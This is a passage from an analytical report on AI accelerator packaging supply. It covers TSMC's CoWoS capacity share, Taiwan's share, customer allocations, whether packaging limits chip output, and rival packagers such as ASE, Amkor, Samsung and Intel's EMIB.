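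CoWoS lines package a mixture of products. An earlier Morgan Stanley estimate, reported by GMT8 Press, was that Nvidia would get 5.4 million chips from 510,000 wafers in 2026, or between ten and eleven per wafer. The bank's September figures, as reported by 金融界, imply about 21 per wafer for AMD's Venice, 20 to 30 for Microsoft's Maia 200 accelerator, and about four for a 9-reticle package. (The table lists five for that size, but fewer would fit if the package is longer than it is wide.) Venice is a server CPU, not an accelerator, and other wafers are used for network switches. Multiplying total CoWoS capacity by Nvidia's packages per wafer would therefore overcount AI chips by millions.

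### TSMC's share of capacity

TrendForce reports that TSMC's outsourced packaging partners could have capacity for 50,000–60,000 wafers per month in 2026. At the midpoints of this range and TSMC's own, TSMC would have 130,000 of 185,000 wafers per month, or 70%. Using the ends of the ranges, its share would be between 67% and 74%.

In Morgan Stanley's year-end series, TSMC's share of capacity rose from 72% in 2023 to 84% in 2024, then fell to 75% in 2025. The bank forecasts a share of 70% or 71% in each year from 2026 to 2028. On these forecasts, other firms grow quickly over that period, but only about as quickly as TSMC.

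For accelerators alone, TSMC's share is probably well above 70%. DIGITIMES expected only about 8% of high-end AI accelerators in 2025 to use CoWoS-like packaging from other firms. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (November 2026) reported that TSMC's lines were full and that it was giving accelerators priority, so server CPU orders were moving to ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor. Much of the capacity outside TSMC is therefore used for orders that TSMC had no room for.

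The 70% also leaves out most of Intel's packaging. Morgan Stanley puts EMIB-M, an established version of Intel's method, at 110,000 wafers per month but excludes it from its total for this kind of packaging. Including it would cut TSMC's share to 44%. That figure understates TSMC's position, because Intel uses part of this capacity for its own server CPUs and it isn't clear that an Intel wafer and a CoWoS wafer represent the same amount of work. But any claim about TSMC's "share of advanced packaging" depends on which kinds of packaging are counted.

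### Taiwan's share

Governments care where the lines are as well as who owns them. ASE and SPIL are Taiwanese, while Amkor is American. Suppose that all of TSMC's CoWoS lines and ASE's and SPIL's lines are in Taiwan, and all of Amkor's are outside Taiwan.

According to 华尔街见闻, ASE and SPIL should together have 30,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026 and Amkor 20,000. Dividing the partners' 55,000 in the same proportion puts 33,000 in Taiwan. Adding TSMC's 130,000 gives Taiwan 88% of the total. DIGITIMES, however, expects ASE and SPIL to overtake Amkor only in 2027. If they have at most half of the partners' capacity until then, Taiwan's share is no more than 85%. In either case, using TSMC's 70% as Taiwan's share underestimates it by about 15 points.

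TSMC is still building heavily in Taiwan, mainly in Tainan and Chiayi. At the July 2026 groundbreaking for the next phase of plants in the Chiayi Science Park, Taiwan's science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, said that the first plant there was in mass production and the second would follow soon, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC to add 2 advanced chip packaging plants in Chiayi* (2026). AsiaOne says the new phase will add two plants, while Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026) says three. TSMC is also running trial production of panel packages in Taoyuan, 金融界 reports. It plans a site for testing materials and equipment in Kaohsiung, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to establish advanced packaging hub in Kaohsiung industrial park* (2026).

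Taiwan's share could still fall while TSMC's holds steady. Morgan Stanley expects most of TSMC's growth in 2028 to be in Arizona, and expects ASE (including SPIL) and Amkor to have roughly 55,000 wafers per month each by the end of that year. Taiwan would have 69% of total capacity if all 60,000 wafers per month that TSMC adds in 2028 were in Arizona, and 85% if none were. TSMC's share would be 70% in both cases.

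### Which designers get the capacity

Epoch AI estimates that four designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. Nvidia took about 377,000 wafers, or 59%. Google had 13%, AMD about 9% and Amazon about 7%. The remaining 13% could be other customers, idle capacity or error in the estimates.

Morgan Stanley's figures for 2026 and 2027 include wafers from packagers other than TSMC, and they measure customer demand, which may exceed what customers receive. The Amazon row comes from 华尔街见闻 and the rest from 金融界.

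| Customer | Wafers, 2026 | Share | Wafers, 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780,000 | 56% | 1,222,000 | 49% |
| Broadcom | 300,000 | 22% | 484,000 | 19% |
| AMD | 130,000 | 9% | 345,000 | 14% |
| Amazon | 88,000 | 6% | 126,000 | 5% |
| MediaTek | 40,000 | 3% | 180,000 | 7% |
| Marvell | 26,000 | 2% | 90,000 | 4% |
| All customers | 1,394,000 | | 2,509,000 | |

Google is missing from the table because it gets its TPUs through Broadcom and MediaTek. Together those two account for 24% of the wafers in 2026 and 26% in 2027. Google's share must be lower, since Broadcom also uses CoWoS for switches and for other customers' chips.

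Nvidia's share falls in 2027 even though it wants over 440,000 more wafers than in 2026. The size of the fall is uncertain. In July, Morgan Stanley put AMD at 530,000 wafers for 2027 and Nvidia's share at 45%. Much of AMD's growth is in server CPUs, so Nvidia's lead in accelerators is larger than its lead in the table.

The six named customers account for about 98% of the wafers in both years. A new chip designer, or a government that wanted its own accelerator, would have to compete for the other 2% or persuade TSMC to take capacity from one of the six.

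## How to tell whether packaging limits AI chip output

Packaging is the binding constraint on AI chip output if one more wafer's worth of it, with every other supply unchanged, would lead to more finished accelerators. Unmet demand for packaging doesn't prove this. TSMC's CoWoS capacity has nearly doubled in 2026 and customers still want more, but they may also be short of processor dies or memory.

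### A worked month

An accelerator needs all of its parts, so a month's output is the smallest of three numbers:

output = min(*L*, *H*, *P*)

Here *L*, *H* and *P* are the numbers of accelerators that the month's supplies of logic (processor dies), HBM and packaging would each allow.

In this example, which uses invented round numbers, each accelerator needs two processor dies and eight memory stacks. The foundry delivers 40,000 wafers with 40 good dies on each, enough for 800,000 accelerators. The memory makers deliver 5.6 million stacks, enough for 700,000. The packaging lines can process 60,000 interposer wafers and get ten good packages from each, enough for 600,000. Packaging therefore limits output to 600,000 accelerators, leaving 400,000 dies and 800,000 memory stacks unused. The table shows what happens as the packager adds capacity.

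| Packaging wafers | Packaging allows | Memory allows | Logic allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 600,000 | 700,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 |
| 70,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 | 800,000 | 700,000 |
| 80,000 | 800,000 | 700,000 | 800,000 | 700,000 |

Up to 70,000 wafers, each extra wafer of packaging yields ten more accelerators. Beyond that it yields none, because memory has run out.

At exactly 70,000, neither more packaging nor more memory would help on its own. Real supply chains are probably often near such a point. Nobody wants to pay for dies that will sit in storage, so each supplier tends to build about as much as the others can match. An executive can then truthfully call wafers, memory and packaging all "tight", but that doesn't tell an outsider which one would raise output if expanded.

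The limiting input can also differ from chip to chip. One designer may lack wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometre process while another, using 5-nanometre wafers, lacks memory. Designers can sometimes trade one input for another. With seven memory stacks per accelerator instead of eight, the memory supply in the example would be enough for 800,000 accelerators, though each would have less memory.

### What Epoch AI's shares show

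Epoch AI made the most detailed public attempt to find the constraint by comparing how much of each input the largest AI chip designers used. It found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90% of both CoWoS capacity and HBM (by value), but only about 12% of advanced logic production. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year.

Epoch AI calculated these shares from its estimates of how many chips each designer sold, plus the parts and unsold chips in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It then converted everything into amounts of logic wafers, memory and packaging. It left out Google's and Amazon's inventories, so it probably understates how much those two used.

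It then divided by the total supply of each input, adjusted for manufacturing lags. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3- to 5-nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices and scaled up for the tenth or so of production that happens elsewhere. That gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For memory it used Micron's estimates of the HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, which come to about $31.6 billion after that adjustment. For packaging it used the estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity. (The 87% given earlier for the same four designers appears to be the same packaging measured against calendar-2025 capacity, which was larger.)

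These three totals measure different things. The packaging total is capacity, so a share above 90% means the lines were nearly full, if the capacity estimates are right. The memory total is sales. Accelerator designers will buy nearly all HBM in any year because few other products use it, so their share would be about the same even if SK Hynix had idle lines.

Full packaging lines are weaker evidence of a packaging bottleneck than they seem. TSMC builds CoWoS lines mainly for accelerators and a few other very large chips, and it adds them when it sees orders coming. If it forecast those orders perfectly, its lines would be full even though no customers were waiting.

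The logic share has the opposite problem. Epoch AI's total counts the wafers TSMC sold, so the remaining 88% went to other customers, mostly makers of phones, laptops and servers. An accelerator designer could have had those wafers only if TSMC had taken them from another customer. The total also combines process families that can't replace each other at short notice, so a surplus in one would not help a chip designed for another. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a 4-nanometre process that belongs to the 5-nanometre family, while AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU use 3 nanometres.

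Still, logic had more room for reallocation than packaging did in 2025, which supports Epoch AI's conclusion without proving it. The four designers used 12% of logic wafers, or about 400,000. To double that, they would have needed roughly one in seven of the logic wafers that went to everyone else, which would have been painful for phone makers but possible. But they already used 90% of CoWoS wafers, so outbidding every other customer would have increased their packaging by about a ninth at most.

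We also can't tell from these shares whether packaging or memory is the limit, because both are above 90%. The shares are also for 2025, and there is now less left to take from phones than they suggest. By the third quarter of 2026, smartphones brought in only 21% of TSMC's revenue, while high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and server processors, brought in 68% (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

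### Evidence that would be stronger

The clearest sign would be a growing stock of finished processor dies waiting for a packaging slot, like the 400,000 left over in the example. No company publishes such a count. Epoch AI had to assume that half of Nvidia's and AMD's unfinished inventory was bare dies and half was dies already joined to their memory, so its study can't show whether dies were piling up.

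TSMC's own accounts don't help much either. Its inventory rose by seven days to 87 days in the second quarter of 2026, which TSMC attributed mainly to its new 2-nanometre process, and fell to 82 days in the third. Even without a stockpile of unpackaged dies, packaging may still be the constraint, because a chip designer that knows in January it will get only 600,000 packages will order only enough dies to fill them.

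Prices are easier to observe but harder to interpret. In late October 2026, *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？*, from the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網, reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20% and that packaging was taking longer to deliver. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives the same figure. TSMC has not confirmed it.

A 20% rise in packaging prices would add only about 3% to the buyer's component bill, because packaging makes up about a sixth of it. Few designers would cancel orders over that, so the rise would do little to close a real shortage. Prices could also rise without a shortage. A dominant supplier can raise them whenever it likes, and C.C. Wei said in July that TSMC was paying inflated prices for its own tools. By then, price rises had also spread well beyond CoWoS. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports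 increases at other packaging companies and at foundries that run older processes.

TSMC's prices are a poor gauge of scarcity because the company chooses to charge less than customers would pay. Wei told analysts on the July call that he would like to raise prices four- or fivefold but that his customers could not survive it. He also said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, which covers all of its memory, not just HBM. TSMC's margin was 67.7%. Memory makers have let prices rise to match the shortage, while at TSMC the shortage mostly means that some customers have to wait.

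Queues can also mislead, because customers exaggerate. If three designers each plan to win half of the same market, their orders add up to 150% of it. Wei made a similar point about his customers' forecasts: "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC sends people to check on the progress of AI data centres so that its chips don't end up in a warehouse. Outsiders can't check reported figures for excess demand this way, and part of that excess may disappear as soon as supply catches up.

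The remaining evidence is how TSMC allocates packaging when it can't serve everyone. It has been giving priority to accelerators while server processors move to other packagers, which it would have little reason to allow if it had spare capacity. In July, Wei also welcomed outside packaging because it would let customers use more of TSMC's wafers. Extra packaging would not sell more wafers if wafers were the limit for every customer, so his remark implies that at least some customers could have had dies and lacked only somewhere to package them. This is the most useful evidence from 2026 because it concerns the effect of adding packaging, though Wei was answering a question about a competitor and had reason to sound relaxed.

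### How the constraint has moved since 2023

Packaging was most clearly the limit in 2023. That July, Wei told analysts that TSMC could make enough wafers for AI chips but did not have enough CoWoS capacity to fill all the orders. In September Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company could meet about 80% of customers' needs and that the shortage should ease in about a year and a half. These statements are more useful than most later ones because they identify packaging, not wafers, as the input in short supply.

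Liu's timetable pointed to early 2025. This fits fairly well with Epoch AI's account, in which packaging was the tightest input until about then and memory was the tightest afterwards. But the packaging shortage continued alongside other shortages. By October 2025, TSMC described both its wafer and its packaging capacity for AI as very tight, according to a summary of its earnings call by the software company VectorShift.

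Reports in 2026 conflict on whether the gap between packaging supply and demand was closing. TrendForce relayed an estimate that the gap for CoWoS would narrow from about 20% to 10%. Then, on the July call, Wei said packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He added that the back end was "still in shortage mode, the gap is bigger", without saying bigger than what. The estimate was a forecast, and demand growing faster than the forecaster expected could explain the difference, so it would be unwise to rely on the 10% figure.

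On the same call, Wei described a shortage of wafers in equally strong terms. Deutsche Bank analyst Robert Sanders said he and others assumed demand for processes of 3 nanometres and below was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the gap was actually larger. Wei gave no number but called it "very big".

If the analysts' range is right, TSMC could meet 67–77% of demand for its newest wafers. If the 10–20% packaging shortfall is a share of demand, TSMC could meet 80–90% of packaging demand, and wafers would be in shorter supply than packaging. This comparison is only suggestive, because neither figure has a firm source and wafer demand includes phones and processors that don't need CoWoS.

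It does agree with what TSMC is building. The company is adding 3-nanometre plants, although it normally stops expanding a process once it has reached its planned capacity, and it is converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to 3 nanometres. It would probably not convert that equipment if 5-nanometre wafers were its scarcest product. Wei's two statements could both be true if wafer supply limited the output of 3-nanometre chips, while packaging or memory limited the output of chips made on older processes. No public data break the shortage down by chip, so this is a guess.

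Wafers still looked scarce in the autumn. In September, Chen (2026) reported that TSMC's 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS capacity were all in short supply and that TSMC was changing how it allocated them. According to 郑, Wei said on the October earnings call that the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large, that customers kept raising their requests, and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

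The most recent evidence is EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026), published on 4 December. It ranks a shortage of wafers first among Broadcom's supply constraints, ahead of packaging, optical components and circuit boards. The brief article forecasts pressure on both wafers and packaging through 2027 and 2028 but gives no source for the forecast. If that ranking is right, Broadcom would gain little from more CoWoS capacity alone.

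Packaging was probably the limit on AI chip output from 2023 to early 2025, and has been one of several limits since. It may matter less in 2027. TSMC can still respond within a year to a shortage it notices now, given the lead times for packaging tools. New wafer plants are further off. According to 张, the next 3-nanometre plant in Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter. Another in Tainan and one in Japan should follow in 2028.

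TSMC's budget also suggests that if packaging were the only constraint, a modest shift of money could remove it fairly quickly. The company plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026. Advanced wafer processes will get $42 billion to $51 billion of that, while packaging, testing, mask making and a few smaller items will share 10–20%, or $6 billion to $13 billion. Wei said the company directs money to whichever tools are the bottleneck, sometimes in the front end and sometimes in the back end.

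Repeating Epoch AI's exercise for 2027 could be misleading. Morgan Stanley expects server processors to take more of TSMC's CoWoS capacity that year, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). The share that goes into accelerators could therefore fall even if accelerator designers are still as short of packaging as before.

### Why a shortage is different from a chokepoint

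A part can be in short supply without being a chokepoint, because a chokepoint depends on how many firms can supply the part. In July Wei listed power-management chips among the parts that AI data centres could not get enough of. Foundries make these chips on processes that date from around 2000 and that many companies run. A buyer may wait months for them, but no single firm or government can cut off its supply.

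The opposite case is an ample input with a single supplier. In the third row of the table, the packager has capacity for 80,000 wafers and memory limits output to 700,000 accelerators. Suppose one company owns all of that capacity and its government orders it to withhold an eighth of it. Output stays at 700,000, because 70,000 wafers are still enough. If the government orders it to withhold all of it, output falls to zero. A partial cut reduces output only when packaging is scarce or close to it, but a complete ban reduces output regardless.

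If ten companies own equal shares of the 80,000, one of them can refuse all work without changing output. If they own equal shares of only 60,000, the same refusal cuts output by 60,000 accelerators a month until somebody builds replacement capacity. So a small supplier can have some leverage, but only during a shortage.

News of shortages can help someone judging export controls identify what limits world chip output, but not how much a particular buyer would gain from new packaging capacity. If memory or wafers are the limit, a new packaging plant outside Taiwan adds no accelerators to the world's total. It can still matter a great deal to a buyer who fears losing access to TSMC, provided the buyer has dies and memory to package there.

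Shortages make it easier for a sole supplier to use its power. When customers are queuing, TSMC can turn one away and sell the slot to the next without losing revenue. When lines are idle, each refusal costs it revenue, so it would have more reason to lobby against a government that demanded it turn customers away.

A shortage weakens TSMC's position over time. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, describes demand moving to other foundries, packagers and testing companies because TSMC has no spare capacity. Those orders give newcomers practice and revenue. If TSMC catches up with demand in 2027, fewer orders will go elsewhere, and its hold on packaging could last longer.

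## Whether other firms can take over CoWoS work

A second source is another company that can supply something a buyer already gets elsewhere. In packaging, the term covers three different arrangements. TSMC can subcontract one step, such as making the interposer, and do the rest itself. An OSAT can do the whole job in a process much like CoWoS, or a rival such as Intel can join the same dies using its own method. Subcontracting gives TSMC more capacity but leaves the designer just as dependent on TSMC. The other two arrangements let a designer do without TSMC's packaging, though TSMC usually still makes the processor dies.

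### What a designer has to change

Subcontracting requires the least change because the interposer's design stays the same. Engineers only have to check that the new supplier's version is as flat as the old one and has the same electrical properties.

If an OSAT does the whole job, the designer usually has to redraw the interposer, because each packager has its own rules for minimum wire width and spacing. The dies can stay the same if the OSAT can match TSMC's bump spacing. But a different underfill and moulding compound change how the package bends and sheds heat, so the designer has to model both again and repeat the long reliability tests.

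Moving a chip from CoWoS to a rival process can require changes to the die itself. A CoWoS die has fine bumps all over, while a die in Intel's EMIB has fine bumps only where it overlaps a bridge and coarser ones elsewhere. A die designed for CoWoS may therefore need a new bump layout and new wiring in its top layers, and its memory circuits have to sit above the bridges.

| | TSMC subcontracts a step | An OSAT does the whole job | A rival uses its own process |
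|---|---|---|---|
| Example | GlobalFoundries | ASE, SPIL, Amkor | Intel |
| Interposer | Same design, new supplier | Redrawn | Replaced by bridges in the substrate |
| Bumps on the dies | Same | Same, if the spacing matches | Often a new layout |
| Heat and bending | Spot checks | New models and full tests | New models and full tests |
| Shortest time to qualify | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months with new dies |

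The times in the last row are rough minimums calculated from earlier figures: eight weeks to package the samples, nine weeks for the storage test, and another eight weeks if the foundry first has to make new dies. If the samples fail at the end of the storage test, a second round of packaging and testing adds four months. The minimums don't include the design work beforehand or the increase to full production afterwards.

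C.C. Wei gave a much longer estimate on TSMC's July 2026 call, saying it takes about five years to choose a technology, try it on test chips, prepare capacity and ramp up. But he was answering a question about competition in wafers, and he had reason to stress the difficulty. Moving only the packaging should be quicker, because the transistors stay the same.

Switching is cheapest when a new chip is due, because the chip needs a new package and a fresh round of tests anyway. If TSMC stopped packaging its chips, a designer that had prepared nothing would probably lose a year or more, while one with a qualified second source could start moving orders at once, provided that source had enough capacity.

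### GlobalFoundries and UMC make interposers

GlobalFoundries, an American foundry focused on older processes, agreed in October 2026 to make silicon interposers for TSMC. Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026) reports that the agreement is worth $2 billion over five years and that volume production should start ramping up in the first half of 2028. That averages $400 million a year, about a twentieth of what the four big American designers spent on CoWoS in 2025.

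Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* confirms that the interposers are for CoWoS. HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos chipgyártási alkut kötött a GF és a TSMC* (2026) specifies CoWoS-S and says GlobalFoundries will work as a subcontractor. If they are for CoWoS-S, they are unlikely to go into the largest accelerators, because TSMC recommends its other versions of CoWoS for anything above 3.3 reticles.

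The deal does little to help a chip designer become independent of TSMC, because the interposers go to TSMC. But it gives a second company, GlobalFoundries, practice at making them in volume. An OSAT that wanted to offer a complete package could later buy interposers from it, if the contract allows.

The Taiwanese foundry UMC made the interposer for AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, a 2015 graphics card that was the first with HBM. TSMC made the processor die, and ASE assembled the package. So companies other than TSMC could put HBM beside a processor more than ten years ago. But the Fury X's interposer was only about 1.2 reticles in area and carried four memory stacks.

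### ASE, SPIL and Amkor can do the whole job

ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor are the outsourced assembly and test firms (OSATs) with the most capacity for this work. TSMC already outsources some of the last stage, mounting the module on its substrate, to OSATs. This gives them experience with large packages that warp when heated and already carry another company's expensive chips.

TSMC's OSAT partners are thought to have as much capacity now as TSMC had around the middle of 2025, so they are roughly a year and a half behind it in quantity.

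OSATs are further behind TSMC in the difficulty of the work they do. The server CPUs that TSMC has no room for generally have no HBM. At about 21 packages to a wafer, a square interposer for AMD's Venice can be at most about 50 millimetres wide, or three reticles in area. TSMC reached that size in 2022. Success with such a CPU would show that an OSAT can make and join large interposers in volume, but not that it can handle a flagship accelerator.

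Outsourced assembly and test firms (OSATs) package some accelerators, so a chip designer that could accept a smaller package would have an alternative to TSMC. But two of these firms, ASE and SPIL, are Taiwanese, so a designer that switched to them would still depend on a company under Taiwan's jurisdiction.

If ASE (with SPIL) and Amkor reach the capacity that Morgan Stanley forecasts for the end of 2028, together they will have about as much as TSMC has at the end of 2026.

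### Samsung can supply all the parts

Samsung makes advanced processor dies and HBM, and it has its own interposer process, I-Cube. At the start of the decade, it packaged Kunlun, an AI chip from the Chinese company Baidu, with HBM. In 2024 it announced an order from Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, for both 2-nanometre dies and I-Cube packaging.

A designer that took the whole bundle would need nothing from TSMC, which makes Samsung a more complete alternative than any OSAT. But the designer would have to let Samsung make its dies, and Chang and Chao mention reports from May 2026 that the yield of Samsung's 2-nanometre process was in the mid-50s per cent. Moving a chip to another foundry also means redoing its physical design, which is far more work than changing the package. The bundle makes most sense for a new chip, or for a designer that can't get enough wafers from TSMC.

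### How EMIB works

In EMIB, Intel uses small silicon bridges instead of an interposer. It sets them into the substrate under the edges of neighbouring dies and covers them with a thin insulating layer that has connections running up through it. The dies then go directly on the substrate. Signals between neighbouring dies cross the fine wiring in a bridge, and most other connections go straight down through the substrate.

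CoWoS-L also uses bridges, but in a separate layer between the dies and the substrate. Intel embeds its bridges in the substrate itself, so it doesn't need that layer or the step of joining it to the substrate. However, Intel's substrate is harder to make, because each bridge has to be in exactly the right place before any die goes on.

An ordinary EMIB bridge blocks power from below, so current has to go around it. EMIB-T adds through-silicon vias, which carry power up through the bridge to the dies. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) explains that a busy memory interface needs steady power as well as signal connections. The vias should also make it easier to adapt a die designed for CoWoS, since power bumps above a bridge can stay where they are.

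A rough calculation shows how much silicon EMIB saves. Suppose a package has 20 bridges of 50 square millimetres each. Together they cover 1,000 square millimetres, while a nine-reticle interposer covers about 7,700. A 300-millimetre wafer would yield about 1,300 of these bridges, enough for roughly 65 packages, but only five square interposers of nine reticles. (This is one reason to be careful about comparing Intel's capacity in wafers with TSMC's.)

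EMIB saves little silicon compared with CoWoS-L, since both use bridges. Its advantage over CoWoS-L is that its substrates are cut from rectangular panels, so large packages waste less material than they do on a round wafer. *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (권, 2026) describes the design as good for cutting costs and making packages bigger. That is plausible, but the article gives no price that a designer could compare with TSMC's.

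EMIB's weak point is bending. Its fine bumps join silicon directly to the substrate, which expands far more than silicon, whereas those in CoWoS-S join two pieces of silicon that expand at the same rate. Under the assumptions used earlier for a CoWoS module, the substrate would shrink about 40 micrometres more than the die at the edge of a die 33 millimetres long, which is close to the distance between two fine bumps. Bonding tools can limit this movement by heating the die while keeping the substrate cooler. GeekRadar notes that wider substrates are harder to keep flat and that fewer fit on a panel.

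### Intel's reticles and TSMC's are different

At a briefing on 4 December 2026, Intel said it had started making the first batches of an EMIB-T package measuring about 120 by 120 millimetres. 권 reports that the package has 20 bridges, compared with 12 in an 80-millimetre package, and that Intel calls it a nine-reticle package. Lee Seok-hee, who runs Intel's packaging business, said no other company had started producing packages of that size.

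That sounds hard to square with Wei's claim in October that only TSMC could produce five-reticle packages in volume.

Intel counts reticles by adding up the area of the processor and memory dies, while TSMC measures the interposer under them, according to GeekRadar. The interposer is larger than the dies it carries because it also has gaps and margins. If dies cover 80% of it, TSMC's 5.5-reticle package holds 4.4 reticles of silicon, about half as much as Intel's new nine-reticle package.

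This doesn't contradict Wei, who was talking about volume production. Intel has made its first batches and plans to increase output in 2027. TSMC is ahead in the packages it can deliver now, though Intel may have begun making a larger one. In 2028, Intel aims to exceed 12 reticles and TSMC plans to reach 14, but TSMC's measure is less demanding.

### Who has committed to EMIB

Microsoft is the first company to commit publicly to EMIB, according to Shilov's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (2026). Intel (2026) announced the agreement on 18 November as part of a wider Azure cloud deal that includes Intel's server processors. 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no contract value, purchase quantity or expected revenue.

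It also left open which chip will use EMIB. Microsoft's first two Maia accelerators used CoWoS-S, so moving a later Maia to Intel would mean switching from TSMC's packaging. The processor dies of the Maia 300, which Microsoft launched in October, are made on TSMC's 2-nanometre process family, so a Maia 300 packaged by Intel would still depend on TSMC for its most important part.

Intel also lists Amazon's cloud business and the network equipment maker Cisco as customers of its packaging business in general, according to 권, so neither is necessarily using EMIB-T. The first EMIB-T customer, which Intel did not name, has finished its design. Intel has also validated HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for its nine-reticle packages. It has supplied customers with more than 20 test chips in 2026, but these are better evidence of interest than of commitment, because a designer may build a test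 chip only to gain a better bargaining position with TSMC.

Intel can manufacture on a large scale. It has shipped more than 150 million products that use EMIB-M, the established version of EMIB, or Foveros, its method for stacking dies. It has used EMIB in its own server processors and GPUs. But Intel can adjust its own chips to suit its packaging line, and most of the 150 million products were probably far smaller than an AI accelerator.

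EMIB-T's yield is harder to judge. Reports in May put it at about 90%, and *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, 2026) gave the same figure in August. In December Lee said only that substrate yield was above Intel's year-end target. Intel has not disclosed a yield for the 120-millimetre package.

The size of the loss depends on what the 90% yield measures. If it is the yield of finished packages, the customer loses $1 million of parts per thousand packages started, as in the earlier example. If it is the yield of substrates before any dies are attached, and a substrate costs $500, Intel would throw away about 111 substrates for every thousand good ones. That would cost about $55,000, which a designer could easily accept.

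In the same example, each working accelerator cost about $12,140 with TSMC's packaging. A rival that packaged the same $10,000 of parts for free would need a finished-package yield of at least 82% to match that, so no discount on packaging could make up for a lower yield.

### Why TSMC might welcome its rivals

The outside packaging that Wei welcomed in July, on the grounds that it would help TSMC sell wafers, was Intel's EMIB-T.

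His welcome could mean that packaging is ceasing to be a source of power. A company that expected to control a step for many years would have little reason to encourage its customers to learn a competitor's process. Once a designer has qualified EMIB-T for one chip, it can use the process again, so a refusal by TSMC to package its next chip would be much less of a threat.

The other reading is that TSMC is letting other firms take its overflow CoWoS work because its market power comes mainly from wafers. Spending figures support this. TSMC's results and guidance imply revenue of about $122 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers paid $8.3 billion for CoWoS that year, or about 7% of that revenue. After CoWoS and memory, at most $12.3 billion of their component spending was left for processor dies, or up to $1.50 for every dollar they spent on CoWoS.

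When TSMC's packaging lines are full, it can sell more dies if Intel packages them, and it loses no packaging revenue. When the lines have spare capacity, TSMC would have sold those dies anyway, so it loses the packaging revenue to Intel. If this is why Wei is welcoming, he should become less so as the shortage eases.

By October Wei sounded less relaxed. 张 quotes him as saying that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others and wanted every opportunity it could get. He was talking about capacity in general, and had just described plans for 3-nanometre wafers, so he wasn't responding directly to Intel. An analyst also asked whether TSMC would step in if a competitor failed to deliver its packages. Wei didn't answer directly, but said the first priority was getting TSMC's customers' products to market.

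The evidence from 2026 fits better with other firms taking TSMC's overflow than with their winning orders it wanted to keep. TSMC's lines are full, it has hired GlobalFoundries to make more interposers, and outsourced assembly and test firms (OSATs) are taking many orders it has no room for. Even so, Intel's engineers learn as much from an overflow order as they would from one won from TSMC.

If Microsoft qualifies EMIB for a chip with TSMC dies, a government could still stop the chip by blocking the sale of the dies, but barring TSMC from packaging it would only cause delay and expense.

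### How to tell that a second source is real

Announcements come long before usable capacity, and some never lead to any. Four kinds of evidence are much harder than an announcement to produce without a working line. The table shows the status of each for EMIB-T as of early December 2026.

| Evidence | What would count | EMIB-T so far |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped products | Accelerators with HBM in customers' data centres | First batches in production, customer unnamed |
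| Repeat orders | The same designer using it for its next chip | Too early |
| Disclosed revenue | Packaging sales to outside customers, reported separately | No value given for the Microsoft deal |
| Yield at comparable size | Finished packages of at least five reticles, with the measure stated | About 90% reported, size and steps not specified |

Shipped products are the easiest evidence to check, because an independent laboratory can buy one, cut it open and see how the dies connect. But a designer might use another supplier once, for a minor chip, and then go back to TSMC. A repeat order with that supplier is better evidence because by then the designer has seen its actual yield and delays, and it is stronger still if TSMC had room for the order.

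Revenue shows scale, as long as it excludes packaging that a firm does for its own chips. This matters most for Intel and Samsung, which package many of their own chips. A yield figure is useful only if it covers finished packages and is reported with their size. A 98% yield on a three-reticle CPU package would be weak evidence that an OSAT could package a nine-reticle accelerator successfully.

The same tests apply to ASE, SPIL, Amkor and Samsung. The OSATs have a stronger record of shipped products than Intel because they already package some accelerators for outside customers, but those products don't show that the OSATs can match TSMC's largest packages. Intel's test will come in 2027, when it plans to raise EMIB-T production.

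## How far packaging plants outside Taiwan have come

A packaging plant goes through six stages: the owner announces it, breaks ground, completes the building, installs the tools, gets a customer to qualify the line, and starts producing in volume. A headline about packaging "coming to" a country can refer to any of these stages. All the plants planned for Arizona are still at the first or second.

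The announcement of a plant gives little idea of when production will start, but by the time a company breaks ground, it has usually published a schedule that outsiders can check. Amkor, for example, broke ground on its Arizona campus in October 2025 and plans to start production in early 2028.

The last stages of opening a plant can go quickly where the staff already know the work. TrendForce (2025) reported in December 2025 that TSMC had recently started installing and testing equipment at a new plant in Chiayi, Taiwan. By July 2026 a plant there was in mass production. If it was the same plant, it went from installing its first equipment to mass production in less than a year. A first plant in a new country will probably take longer, because its staff are new and there is no nearby production line to borrow engineers from.

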